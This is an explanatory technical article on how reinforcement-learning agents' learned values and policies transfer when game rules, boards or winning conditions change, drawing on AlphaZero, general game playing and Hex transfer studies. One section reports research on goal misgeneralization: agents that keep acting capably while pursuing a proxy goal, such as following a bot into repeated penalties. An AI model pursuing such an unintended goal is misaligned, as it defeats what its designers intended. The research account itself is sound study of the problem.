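# How learned goals and evaluations generalize when the rules of an environment change

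## Rewards, values and rules: why a change of rules makes learned judgements wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any human, and engineers use the same methods to control robots. Each program learns under a particular set of rules. A chess program plays millions of games in which bishops move diagonally and checkmate wins, and what it learns fits those rules.

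If somebody then changes a rule, the agent keeps everything it has learned, but part of it is now wrong. Which part depends on what the agent stored and which rule changed. Games are useful for studying this problem because their rules are explicit, so an experimenter can change one and leave the others alone. The problem also occurs outside games, such as when a robot that learned to walk in a simulator has to cross a real floor.

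### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes as they happen, for example 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The dynamics determine what each action leads to. In a game, they are the rules of movement, capture and turn order. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation, given the rules and the agent's policy.

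Value is a forecast of future reward. In chess, capturing the enemy queen earns no reward, because reward comes only at the end of the game. The position after the capture still has a high value, because a player with an extra queen usually wins. That forecast is accurate only as long as queens stay strong and the player knows how to use one.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a state as the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and r₁ is the one after it. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The paper labels every value with both a policy and an environment, since a state's value depends on both. For example, the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, and its value may also change if pawns can move backwards.

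The values of neighbouring states hang together, and the Bellman equation expresses how. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, writes it as:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, R is the reward for that action, and P(s′ | s, π(s)) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum runs over every possible next state. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

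The dynamics enter through P. If they change, the values that satisfied the equation at s may no longer do so, even though R is the same. The error also spreads to every state that can lead to s, because V(s) appears on the right-hand side of the equation for those states. Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2023), in *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a value function "entangles" the dynamics, the agent's behaviour and the objective. A reward function is in principle free of that mixture, though one learned from data can also pick up traces of the old dynamics.

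An agent could go back to the equation and solve it again with the new P. Many agents can't, because they never had P in the first place. Temporal-difference learning, a classic way of learning values from experience, nudges the stored value after each move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and s′ is the state that came next. As Plaat notes, the update does not use P. The dynamics affect the stored values only through the sampled moves, so the agent finishes training with values that suit the old rules but no record of the rules themselves. Researchers call such methods model-free. Model-based methods use a learned or supplied model of the dynamics and can plan with it.

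### One closed door

In a small example, an agent starts in state S and can reach the goal G either through L or through A and then B. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

L and B are each one move from the reward, so both have value 1. A is one move further back, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From S, going through L is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going through A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that plays well goes through L, so S has value 0.9. Suppose the agent learned all four values exactly during training.

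Now close the exit from L. An agent that steps into L is stuck, and the episode ends with nothing.

| State | Stored value | Correct value once L is closed |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Changing one door has made two of the four values wrong. An agent that relies on its stored values still compares 0.9 with 0.81, so it goes to L and gets 0 instead of the best available return, 0.81. The agent's goal is still G, and its ability to move about has not changed.

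Suppose the same agent has the new map and looks two moves ahead before it chooses. Going to L leads nowhere, so the total is 0. Going to A and then B earns no reward on the way but ends in a state with stored value 1, which is worth 0.81 after two moves of discounting. The agent goes to A, plans again from there, and reaches G. Its table still lists L at 1, but the error does no harm because the search went past L and never used that entry.

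Two moves are enough here partly by luck, because the episode ends in L. If the agent could wait there instead, a two-move search could go to L, wait, and finish on the stale value of 1. That line would be worth 0.81, the same as the line through A and B. A three-move search would break the tie, because the waiting line would fall to 0.729 while the line through A and B would reach G and stay at 0.81. As long as γ is below 1, a wrong value at the end of a search counts for less the further away it is.

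### Board, dynamics and winning condition

Rule changes come in three kinds, and tic-tac-toe can illustrate each. An experimenter can change the size or shape of the board, say from three by three to four by four. They can also change the dynamics, so that a mark falls to the lowest empty square in its column, or the winning condition, so that whoever completes three in a row loses. Wulfmeier and colleagues give a longer list for reinforcement learning in general, which includes new reward functions, new dynamics, new state or action spaces, and changes in what the agent can observe or where it starts. In their terms, a new board is mostly a change of state and action space.

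A new board or new dynamics don't change the goal. Three in a row still wins, but the agent's evaluation, meaning its estimate of which positions tend to lead there, is out of date. A new board also creates a practical problem, because a table of values has no entries for the new squares and many neural networks accept only one size of input.

If the winning condition changes instead, so that a row of three loses, an agent that behaves as before will build its row and lose. Any skill it shows in blocking and forking makes things worse. Its stored values are wrong in this case too, but the reason is that they predict the old reward, and so they steer play towards the old goal.

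The same thing happens on the small map if the reward moves from G to B, with the episode ending at either. The best route is then from S through A to B, with a return of 0.9. The old agent still takes the route it learned, through L to G, and collects no reward. Search helps here only if it uses the new reward as well as the map, because a planner with a perfect map and the old reward would still go to G.

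### How an AlphaZero-style program learns its values

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the standard design for combining stored judgements with search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a number v, an estimate of the game's expected result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses the usual names for these outputs, the policy head and the value head. A network with both is called a policy-value network.

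Training starts from random weights and consists of self-play: the program plays both sides. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step the search favours moves that it has tried seldom, moves to which the network gives a high p, and moves that have led to positions with a high v. The share of simulations that each move attracts becomes a set of search probabilities m, and the program picks its actual move from these. When the game is over, the rules of the game score the final position as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

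(z − v)² − m · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls v towards the actual result of the game. The logarithmic term pulls p towards the move probabilities that search produced. The last term keeps the weights small, and c sets how strongly it does so. Games from the improved network then replace older games in the queue of training data, and the cycle repeats. The published runs lasted 700,000 steps.

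Since z comes from the rules, the value head learns to predict the results of games that AlphaZero plays against itself under the training rules. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, so each network learned only from its own game. The policy head has the same limitation, because it has learned which moves were worth searching under the old rules. It also directs the simulations, so a move that a new rule has made strong may get few of them at first, even when the search follows the new rules perfectly.

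A network can depend less on one way of scoring if it predicts a game's outcome instead of its value. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses this approach where the reward for a given outcome shifts during training, so that a stored value would soon be out of date. The network predicts a win, draw or loss and the number of moves remaining, and the program converts that prediction into a value using the current scoring. This would help with some changes of winning condition, such as a new bonus for quick wins. It would help only partly, because the predicted outcomes still come from games between players who were trying to do well under the old scoring.

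### What search under the new rules can repair

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, offers a theory of why search makes up for bad stored values. He divides programs like AlphaZero into off-line training, which produces the evaluation, and on-line play, which looks ahead and uses the evaluation only where the lookahead stops. He shows that choosing a move by one-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation. Newton's method repeatedly solves a straight-line approximation of an equation at the current guess, and once the guess is fairly close, the error shrinks very fast. Moderately wrong values can therefore still produce nearly optimal play. Longer lookahead makes the method work for a wider range of errors. For problems with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a long enough lookahead gives optimal play however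 wrong the stored values are.

Changing the environment's parameters changes the Bellman equation, so the old values become a worse starting guess for its solution. But lookahead with the new model is still a Newton step toward solving the new equation.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a point on a line that a controller must push to zero. Each unit of push moves the point by b, and the penalty at each step is the squared distance from zero plus half the squared push. With b = 2, the lowest achievable total penalty is about 1.11 times the squared starting distance. If b doubles to 4, his formulas give a multiple of about 3.03 for a controller that keeps its old policy. A controller that keeps the old value estimate of 1.11 but looks one step ahead with the new b gets about 1.030, which matches the optimum for b = 4 to three decimal places.

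That recovery is remarkable, but the problem is very easy. The costs are smooth and the stored value was only slightly off, whereas closing the exit from L changed a value from 1 to 0. Two-player games are also harder in theory, because their Bellman equations can lack concavity, which Bertsekas notes helps Newton's method converge. The recovery also depends on having the new model. Bertsekas remarks that the rules of chess "do not change unpredictably in the middle of a game", and that systems whose parameters do change can be far more challenging.

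Search also has a horizon, a limit on how many moves ahead it looks. If a corridor of twenty rooms separates L from G, and another of the same length separates B from G, the route through L is still the shorter one. If the last door of L's corridor is closed after training, a two-move search from S will not reach that door. It will stop at rooms whose learned values are out of date, and the agent will go the wrong way. Chess programs search much deeper than two moves, but games are long enough that the same thing can happen to them.

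Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested whether planning agents overcome this problem with further learning. Their environments have two end points, T1 and T2, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, so the agent should now head for T2 from almost everywhere. During this second phase, the agent trains only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. It therefore sees the change at T1 but has to work out the consequences for everywhere else.

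In a simple gridworld, three planners with learned models did about equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. Its model predicted one move ahead, and it used those predictions to update the values of states chosen at random from the whole map. An otherwise identical planner updated only the state it was currently in, so its values everywhere outside the zone stayed out of date. The third planner also updated states from the whole map, but its model predicted two moves ahead, and those predictions depended on the agent's old policy. Both failed planners mostly wandered back and forth and usually earned nothing. A model-free agent did better by continuing to go to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

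Wan and colleagues then found that two well-known deep-learning planners, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. Earlier work had found the same of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero fails partly because it updates values only along the paths it visits, much like the gridworld planner that updated only its current state. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that this test changes only the rewards, not the dynamics, and proposes harder versions. Still, it seems generally true that having a model doesn't help much if the agent keeps using values that were never updated with that model.

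### Telling a stale value from a wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent that fails after a rule change may have become incompetent, or it may have stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward from the intended one. In their account, capability corresponds roughly to understanding the environment's dynamics, and the goal to understanding its reward.

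An agent that still plays for an old winning condition resembles a case of goal misgeneralization, but it fails because the experimenter changed the goal after training. In the usual cases of goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct during training and stays the same afterwards. The agent learns a proxy goal because, in training, the proxy calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal. The two call for different behaviour in other situations.

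*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it kept following the bot and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. It finished with a score well below zero, whereas random behaviour would usually have scored 0 or 1.

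Lost skill is the easiest of the failures to identify. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it needs little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Langosco and colleagues use a test that needs no tuning. In a gridworld, they compared how well a path fits an agent heading for some square with how well it fits a mechanism with no goal. They found a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for one that got stuck after they moved its starting point.

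Neither test separates a stale value from a wrong goal. On the map with the closed door, suppose two agents walk into L. One is trying to reach G but has an outdated value for L. The other learned in training to head for L itself, because every success had passed through it. They take the same path, both look goal-directed, and a little tuning would probably fix either. If the experimenter then gives each agent the new map and lets it search, the one with the stale value goes round through A and B, while the one with the wrong goal still goes to L. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better knowledge of the dynamics can even make a wrong goal more harmful, because the agent plans more competently towards it.

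This test needs an agent that can search and whose reward is separate from its stored values. A model-free agent has neither feature, and it isn't clear that "stale value" and "wrong goal" always mean different things in such an agent. The obvious substitute is to read the values directly, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin had always been against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the agent that estimates value rated the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was there, which points to a wrong goal and not just an outdated route. But when they made the end wall permeable, the part that chooses actions took the agent through it in all 114 trials that got that far, away from the spot with the highest value estimate.

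## General game playing: carrying a value function to a game never seen before

The agent on the map with the closed door had some outdated values, but each still referred to a place on the map. In general game playing, any values a program learned earlier are for positions in other games. The program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, has a short time to study them, and must then play without human help.

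Researchers have tried to start general game-playing programs on a new game with knowledge from games they have already learned. To do so, they had to work out which parts of a value function still apply outside the game in which it was learned.

### Rules in a formal language

The standard language for general game playing is the Game Description Language (GDL), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2005 along with an annual competition. The competition ran until 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025). A GDL description is a list of logical rules, built around a few keywords, that define the players, the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends and the final scores. For example, a tic-tac-toe rule in Strass's *Game Description Language* (2026) lets a player mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn.

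GDL has no built-in boards, cards or arithmetic, so each game description has to define them. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) counts this as a strength because it encourages researchers to develop methods that infer such things from the rules. But a small change to a game can require a large change to its description. Going from three-by-three to four-by-four tic-tac-toe affects many lines, as *Ludii* (2019) points out. Ludii is a later system with built-in game concepts, and the next section covers neural networks transferred between its games.

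In a competition, programs have about one to ten minutes to study the rules. The organisers replace every word that is not a keyword with an arbitrary one, so a program can't recognise chess by looking for "knight". Wins usually score 100, draws 50 and losses 0.

Most successful players have used Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no prior knowledge of the game. Plaat notes that AlphaZero is less general because people have to design its input and output layers for each game. A program can also build an evaluation from the new rules alone. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2011) does this by estimating how many moves each player has, the likely payoff and how near the game is to its end. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version, in which candidate evaluations come directly from the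 rules of 19 unfamiliar games and a tournament picks the best. Both methods avoid applying an old game's evaluation to a new one, but they also make no use of experience from earlier games.

Reusing experience is harder because the program must decide which old positions a new position resembles, and the values learned for those positions must still be roughly right for the new one.

### Positions just before the end

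*Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing* (Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone, 2006) starts with the last few moves of a game, where a short lookahead already gives some information about the result. It uses four hand-defined features: making a winning move, blocking the opponent's win, failing to block it, and creating a fork (a double threat). The definitions don't refer to rows, columns or pieces, so a program can check for these features in any two-player game by simulating a few moves from the rules.

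The program first learned tic-tac-toe, storing a value for each move in each position. For each feature, it then averaged the values of the moves that matched. In the new game, a move that matched a feature started with that feature's average, or with the highest average if it matched several. All other moves started at a default value, and the program then updated the values through ordinary learning.

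Banerjee and colleagues considered learning values for the features directly but decided against it, because features detailed enough to tell important positions apart would probably also reveal which player was moving first. Nothing the program learned as first player would then help it as second player. So they used detailed positions for learning and coarse features for transfer.

They also tested a separate method based on symmetry. The program listed every position of a three-by-three version of the new game and checked which rotations and reflections left the outcomes and moves unchanged. It assumed the same symmetries held on the four-by-four board, so one game could update several equivalent positions at once.

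The new games were four-by-four Connect-3, in which pieces drop down columns and three in a row wins, and four-by-four CaptureGo, in which the first capture wins. The opponent looked one full turn ahead for wins and losses and otherwise moved at random. Over 5,000 games of Connect-3, features and symmetry each led to optimal play sooner than learning from scratch, and features helped far more. In CaptureGo, where the learning curves cover 250,000 games, the program with features played well from the start. Symmetry helped more in CaptureGo than in Connect-3, whose only symmetry is left-right reflection.

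Banerjee and colleagues think the program probably started well in CaptureGo because its features let it look further ahead than its opponent. The values transferred from tic-tac-toe may therefore have contributed little. A program that looked equally far ahead without transferred values might have done as well, but they did not test one.

### The shape of the game tree

Banerjee and Stone (2007), in *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer*, added that comparison and let the program find its own features. The program stores values for afterstates, the positions that its own moves produce. From an afterstate, it simulates every reply by the opponent and every move it could make in response. It labels each resulting position as a win, loss, draw or unfinished game, and then merges branches that look the same.

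For example, suppose the program is playing X in tic-tac-toe. It has just moved and holds the top-left, bottom-left and bottom-right corners. O holds the centre and the top-right corner. X threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O has four replies, none of which wins, and X has three moves after each, which makes twelve continuations. Six of them win for X and six leave the game unfinished.

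After every reply, X has at least one move that wins and at least one that leaves the game unfinished. Merging identical results therefore leaves each reply with two branches, "win" and "unfinished". The four replies are now identical, so they merge too. The tree of 17 positions shrinks to four nodes: the afterstate, one reply, a win and an unfinished game. A double threat in Connect-3 can shrink to the same four nodes, even though the board and the number of moves differ.

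The program found twelve such features in tic-tac-toe. It gave each one the average value of the afterstates that matched it, weighted by how often they had come up. These averages depended on how the games had gone, even though the features came from the rules. A fork is a certain win with correct play and should be worth 100, but the three features that resemble forks had learned values between 54 and 64, probably because many of the afterstates started at the default of 50 and came up too rarely to move far from it. Another feature had a value of about 40 against a competent opponent and 58 against one that made the worst choices near the end of the game.

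The new games were Connect-3 on a five-by-five board, Othello on a four-by-four board and CaptureGo on a three-by-three board. Banerjee and Stone compared three learners over 3,000 matches, averaging ten runs. One used the tic-tac-toe values, one started from scratch, and one looked equally far ahead and set its starting values by minimax, which assumes the opponent plays as well as possible. Against the competent opponent, the transferred values beat learning from scratch in all three games, but minimax beat both. The differences were small, with all average scores on the learning curves above 97 out of 100.

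In Othello, Banerjee and Stone also tried an opponent that moved at random and the one that blundered near the end. Against both, the learner with transferred values improved faster than the minimax learner, because its values came from tic-tac-toe games against the same type of opponent. They acknowledge that lookahead with a more suitable assumption about the opponent would also have learned faster. So beyond what the rules already provide, these values seem to have carried mainly knowledge of the opponent from game to game.

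### Recognising an old game under new names

In *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*, Kuhlmann and Stone (2007) compared the rules themselves. In the table below, the first rule is from tic-tac-toe. The symbol "<=" means "if", so X scores 100 if X has a line.

| Game | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | `(<= (goal x 100) (line x))` |
| Tic-tac-toe with new names | `(<= (goal kettle 100) (plum kettle))` |
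| Inverted tic-tac-toe with new names | `(<= (goal kettle 0) (plum kettle))` |

The program turns every rule into a graph. Each term becomes a node, with edges to its arguments and more edges that record their order. The graph keeps the names of keywords such as "goal" but drops the names of invented words. An additional node connects all the uses of the same word, so the graph still records that the player who has the line is the one who scores. The first two rules in the table produce the same graph. Kuhlmann and Stone sketch a proof that two complete descriptions have matching graphs exactly when they differ only in their invented names and the order of their rules.

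To recognise variants, the program prepares altered graphs of known games. One alteration swaps 100 and 0 in every scoring rule. If a new game's rules match that version of tic-tac-toe, the program identifies the game as tic-tac-toe with an inverted goal and can map the new words to the old ones. With about 100 known games, the search never took more than 27 seconds. It finds only the kinds of variant that Kuhlmann and Stone anticipated, and the three-player and four-player versions of Chinese checkers differ in too many rules for it to match them.

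The kind of variant determines how the program uses an old value V:

| How the new game differs | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Number or arrangement of pieces, or turn limit | V |
| Inverted goal, or playing the other side | 100 − V |
| Board size, or a missing part of the position | Average V of the matching old positions |

Kuhlmann and Stone tested each formula on one pair of games, with 30 trials per learning curve. For the first formula, they moved from five-by-five checkers with five pieces a side to the same game with four. The opponent had already trained for a long time. After 10,000 matches of the old game, the program could reuse an average of 1,113 values, which covered about a third of the positions it met in the new game. It scored higher from the start than learners with less experience, and they had not caught up after 800 matches.

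Transfer to a larger board was less successful. The game was a miniature chess in which White must give checkmate within a fixed number of moves, and the board grew from three by three to four by four. The program evaluated a position on the new board by averaging the old values of its four three-by-three corners. This helped for the first 1,200 matches, but between 2,500 and 4,000 matches a learner that had started from scratch did better. The slowdown was worse after 1,000 matches on the small board than after 100, so Kuhlmann and Stone suspect that the program had adapted too closely to the small board. One likely problem is that two sides of each corner section are not edges of the larger board, so a king that would be trapped on the small board may be able to escape across them.

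Later researchers allowed inexact matches. *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing* (Jung and Hoey, 2021) presents a method that estimates how many changes would turn one rule graph into another and pairs the most similar words. A faster version of the method matched chess with itself in under four seconds and got 95% of the words right. On checkers variants with compulsory jumps, it got 81 to 86% right. Matching chess with checkers, it sensibly paired capturing with jumping but also paired the en passant rule with "greater than".

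They did not test whether these pairings improve play. Jung later tested this in *Graph-Based Mapping for Knowledge Transfer in General Game Playing* and found that knowledge from an earlier game could strengthen tree search, even against a search that used the same general heuristics without transfer.

Games with similar rules can still have different values, though. Inverted tic-tac-toe differs from the original only in where 100 and 0 appear in the scoring rules, so a method that counts rule changes should rate the two games as almost identical. A program that then reused the old values unchanged would play for the wrong goal.

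### When the sign has to change

Kuhlmann and Stone's formula 100 − V avoids that mistake. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the equivalent formula just changes the value's sign. In their test, the program learned ordinary tic-tac-toe and then played the inverted game against an opponent that looked one move ahead. Each match began from a random arrangement of pieces. After 10,000 matches of the ordinary game, the program had a stored value for 68% of the positions it met, and for 700 matches it stayed significantly ahead of a program learning from scratch.

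The formula would be exact if both players kept making the same moves, because every old win would become a loss. But good players change their moves when the goal changes. Suppose X takes the centre in tic-tac-toe and O replies in the middle of an edge. In the ordinary game this reply loses by force, so its value to O is 0, and the formula gives 100 for the inverted game. The reply is actually worth at most 50 there, because X can always avoid losing by answering each of O's moves with the square directly opposite, through the centre. X then never completes a row through the centre, because O holds one end of it, and can complete any other row only after O has completed the opposite one and lost.

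Changing the sign therefore turns the old value into a reasonable first guess, which further learning has to correct. This method also requires the program to know that the goal is inverted. Most changes to a winning condition are not exact inversions and have no such simple formula.

Banerjee and Stone's features need no change of sign, because the program labels wins and losses by the new game's rules. But the features found in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where a player's own move can win or draw but never lose, would be almost useless in the inverted game. There, a player's own move can lose but never win, so the old features don't match any tree that contains a win or loss. Banerjee and Stone note the same gap for Go and Othello, where a player's own move can lose at once. The program would start most positions at the default value and learn from there, which is better than starting with the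 wrong sign.

### Copying a whole network

Generalised AlphaZero extends AlphaZero to any game written in Game Description Language (GDL). It converts the rules into a network of true-or-false statements, whose size determines the input size of a policy-value network. The method works well, but on four games training took 10 to 30 hours, far longer than a ten-minute study period. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher tried to save time by copying the weights from a network trained on a related game and then training further on the new one.

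Every 50 rounds of training, the researchers ran 50 games against a standard tree-search player, then counted the training rounds needed to reach a fixed number of wins. The results below are for copies of a single network, with the settings tuned for the game.

| New game | What changed | Rounds with transfer | Rounds from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 Zig Zag | Winning condition: a zigzag of four also wins | 150 | 400 |
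| Connect-5 | Winning condition: a longer row | 500 | 2,700 |
| Breakthrough Suicide | Winning condition: inverted | 150 | 1,500 |
| Nim | Starting position: different stacks | 300 | 500 |

The Breakthrough result is surprising because nothing in the method corresponds to 100 − V. McEwan and Thielscher don't explain it, but training may be able to reverse a network's evaluations fairly easily. The earlier layers can keep detecting whatever decides the game, and training only has to reverse how the last layer uses it.

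Inverted Connect-4 was harder. It helped to copy a network that had only partly learned the old game and to reset the layer that chooses moves, so that the program would not start out playing as it had in the old game. McEwan and Thielscher also trained one network to imitate experts on several games before copying it. This method did better than the other transfer methods in 14 of 16 variants, but it had difficulty with inverted goals when none of the experts played an inverted game. Adding such an expert improved the results, and a network trained on many variants of Nim had no noticeable trouble when the goal was inverted.

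Both approaches had trouble when the size of the input changed. McEwan and Thielscher added layers in front of the old network to convert the new input, but the resulting network did worse than one trained from scratch for 50 to 100 rounds in Nim and for several hundred rounds on resized Breakthrough boards.

### Values that can be recomputed for a new reward

Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, keep the reward separate from what the program learns about play. They describe each move by a list of measurements φ and write the reward as φ · w, where the weights w express the goal. The program learns the successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of those measurements when the players follow a given pair of policies. The value of a move under those policies is then

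Q = ψ · w

If the goal changes, the program only has to replace w to get the value of its old policies under the new reward. When the goal is exactly inverted, w becomes −w and every value changes sign. This is the same operation as 100 − V and has the same weakness, because the recomputed values are still for the old way of playing. The program improves on this by choosing the moves that look best under the new values, assuming the worst reply by the opponent and the lowest estimate from its stored policies.

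Amatya and colleagues also prove that if two reward functions never differ by more than δ on a single move, a policy's value under one differs from its value under the other by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is ten times δ.

The experiment tested the method in a game on a five-by-five grid, where an evader tries to reach an exit before a pursuer catches it. The measurements include the distance between the players and the evader's distance from each exit. The program trained with one exit and then moved on to three others in turn. Before any further training, its value estimates for the first new exit were off by 0.07, compared with 0.535 for a learner starting from scratch. For the last exit, its error was 0.621, compared with 0.87 for the learner starting from scratch.

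The advantage was gone by 1,000 episodes. The learner that had started from scratch then had the smaller error for all three exits, with 0.128 against 0.319 for the last one. This comparison favours that learner, because Amatya and colleagues treated its values after 2,000 episodes as the correct ones. They also suspect that those values are biased, since its evader won from eight of the nine starting positions, including some where the pursuer had the advantage.

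In all these tests, the exit moved but the rules of movement stayed the same. The successor features ψ depend on where each move leads and on how the opponent responds. If a wall appeared on the grid, changing w would not correct ψ, and the program would have to relearn it for every position the wall affects.

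## Networks moved between board-game variants: what survives a new board and what fails under a new winning condition

McEwan and Thielscher had trouble copying networks between games with different board sizes, because the old network could not take the new board as input. Soemers, Mella and colleagues avoided this problem in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) by using networks that accept any board size. They could then change the board or the winning condition and compare how each change affected the same trained network's play.

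The games come from Ludii, which now describes more than 1,000 board games in a single language. The 2021 version of the study lists a win rate for every pair of games. A revised version, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (2023), also reports some highly successful transfers without further training.

### A network that fits any board

An AlphaZero-style network receives the board as a stack of grids called channels. In Hex, one channel has a 1 on every cell with a black stone and a 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for white stones. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, three cells by three in this study, over these grids and applies the same weights at each position. A filter that responds to a pattern of stones therefore responds to it anywhere on the board, and it needs no extra weights when the board grows.

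Many networks end in a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell and so fits only one size of board. *Polygames*, by Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, describes how to avoid using such a layer, and Soemers and colleagues used their software. The policy head consists only of convolutions, so it produces a grid with a score for a move at each cell. The value head has to produce a single number, so it uses global pooling, which reduces each channel to its maximum and its average over the whole board. A 7×7 board and a 19×19 board give the same number of maxima and averages, and a last layer turns these into a value.

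A network that accepts a larger board may still play badly on it. Each 3×3 convolutional layer carries information only one cell further, and in Hex the result can depend on stones at opposite ends of the board. The networks in this study have about 60 such layers, enough to cross a 19×19 board, but a network trained on 7×7 boards never had to carry information that far. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a network that addresses this by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more passes on a larger map. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes another option, an earlier graph neural network program called Scalable AlphaZero that accepts Othello boards of any size from 5 to 16.

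### Matching channels by meaning

Games can also differ in the number or order of their channels, so Soemers and colleagues match channels by what they represent. For example, they copy the weights attached to the channel for the first player's pieces in Go to the channel for the first player's pieces in Hex.

If a game has several types of piece, the program looks for a piece with the same name in the old game. If there is none, it compares the pieces' rule descriptions by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. A new channel with no counterpart starts with weights of zero, or with random weights if training will continue.

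Moves need a similar treatment. For games in which players only place pieces, such as Hex, the network has one channel for all ordinary moves. For games in which pieces travel, it has 49, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance, with all distances of three or more in the same direction counted together. When a network is transferred from a placing game to a moving game, the program copies the single channel to all 49. When it is transferred from a moving game to a placing game, almost nothing it learned about moves carries over.

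Soemers and colleagues define a correct copy by assuming that the two games are the same game in two encodings, so a correctly copied network should play exactly as it did before. They acknowledge that the games will usually differ, and their matching ignores differences in the rules. Their method copies the old values unchanged, whereas Kuhlmann and Stone's program could recognise an inverted goal by comparing rules and adjust the old values to suit.

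### The experiment

The study covers 39 variants of nine games. Most variants differ only in board size, but some have a different board shape or winning condition. Soemers and colleagues trained one network on each variant for 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. They then moved each network to every other variant of its game, for a total of 150 transfers.

For each transfer, they played 300 games under the new variant's rules between the transferred network and one trained on that variant from the start. A score of 50% means that the two did equally well. They then trained the transferred network on the new variant for 20 hours and repeated the match against the same opponent. Soemers and colleagues count a score below 50% as negative transfer in a 2024 summary, but over 300 games, chance alone can shift an even score by about six percentage points either way.

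Both players ran a tree search of 800 simulations per move. The search used the new rules to determine which moves were legal and whether the game was over, while the network supplied the move probabilities and the values of unfinished positions. "Zero-shot" therefore describes only the network. The program was like the agent that has the new map but keeps its old values.

### Hex and Misère Hex

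In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and tries to connect them with a chain of stones. Exactly one player always succeeds, so there are no draws. In Misère Hex, the player who connects their sides loses. The board, the stones and the legal moves are the same, so a network trained on 11×11 Hex can be transferred to Misère Hex with all its weights unchanged.

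These are some of the win rates from the 2021 version. For the last column, Soemers and colleagues reset the final convolutional layer before each head to random weights and then trained the whole network for the same 20 hours.

| Trained on | Moved to | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 11×11 | Hex 13×13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hex 11×11 | Hex 19×19 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
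| Hex 19×19 | Hex 11×11 | 0% | 44.67% | 36% |
| Hex 9×9 | Misère 11×11 | 0% | 93.67% | 96.33% |
| Hex 11×11 | Misère 11×11 | 0% | 98.33% | 93% |
| Hex 19×19 | Misère 11×11 | 0% | 3.33% | 0.67% |
| Misère 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | 0% | 45.33% | 41% |
| Misère 11×11 | Hex 19×19 | 0% | 21.67% | 84% |

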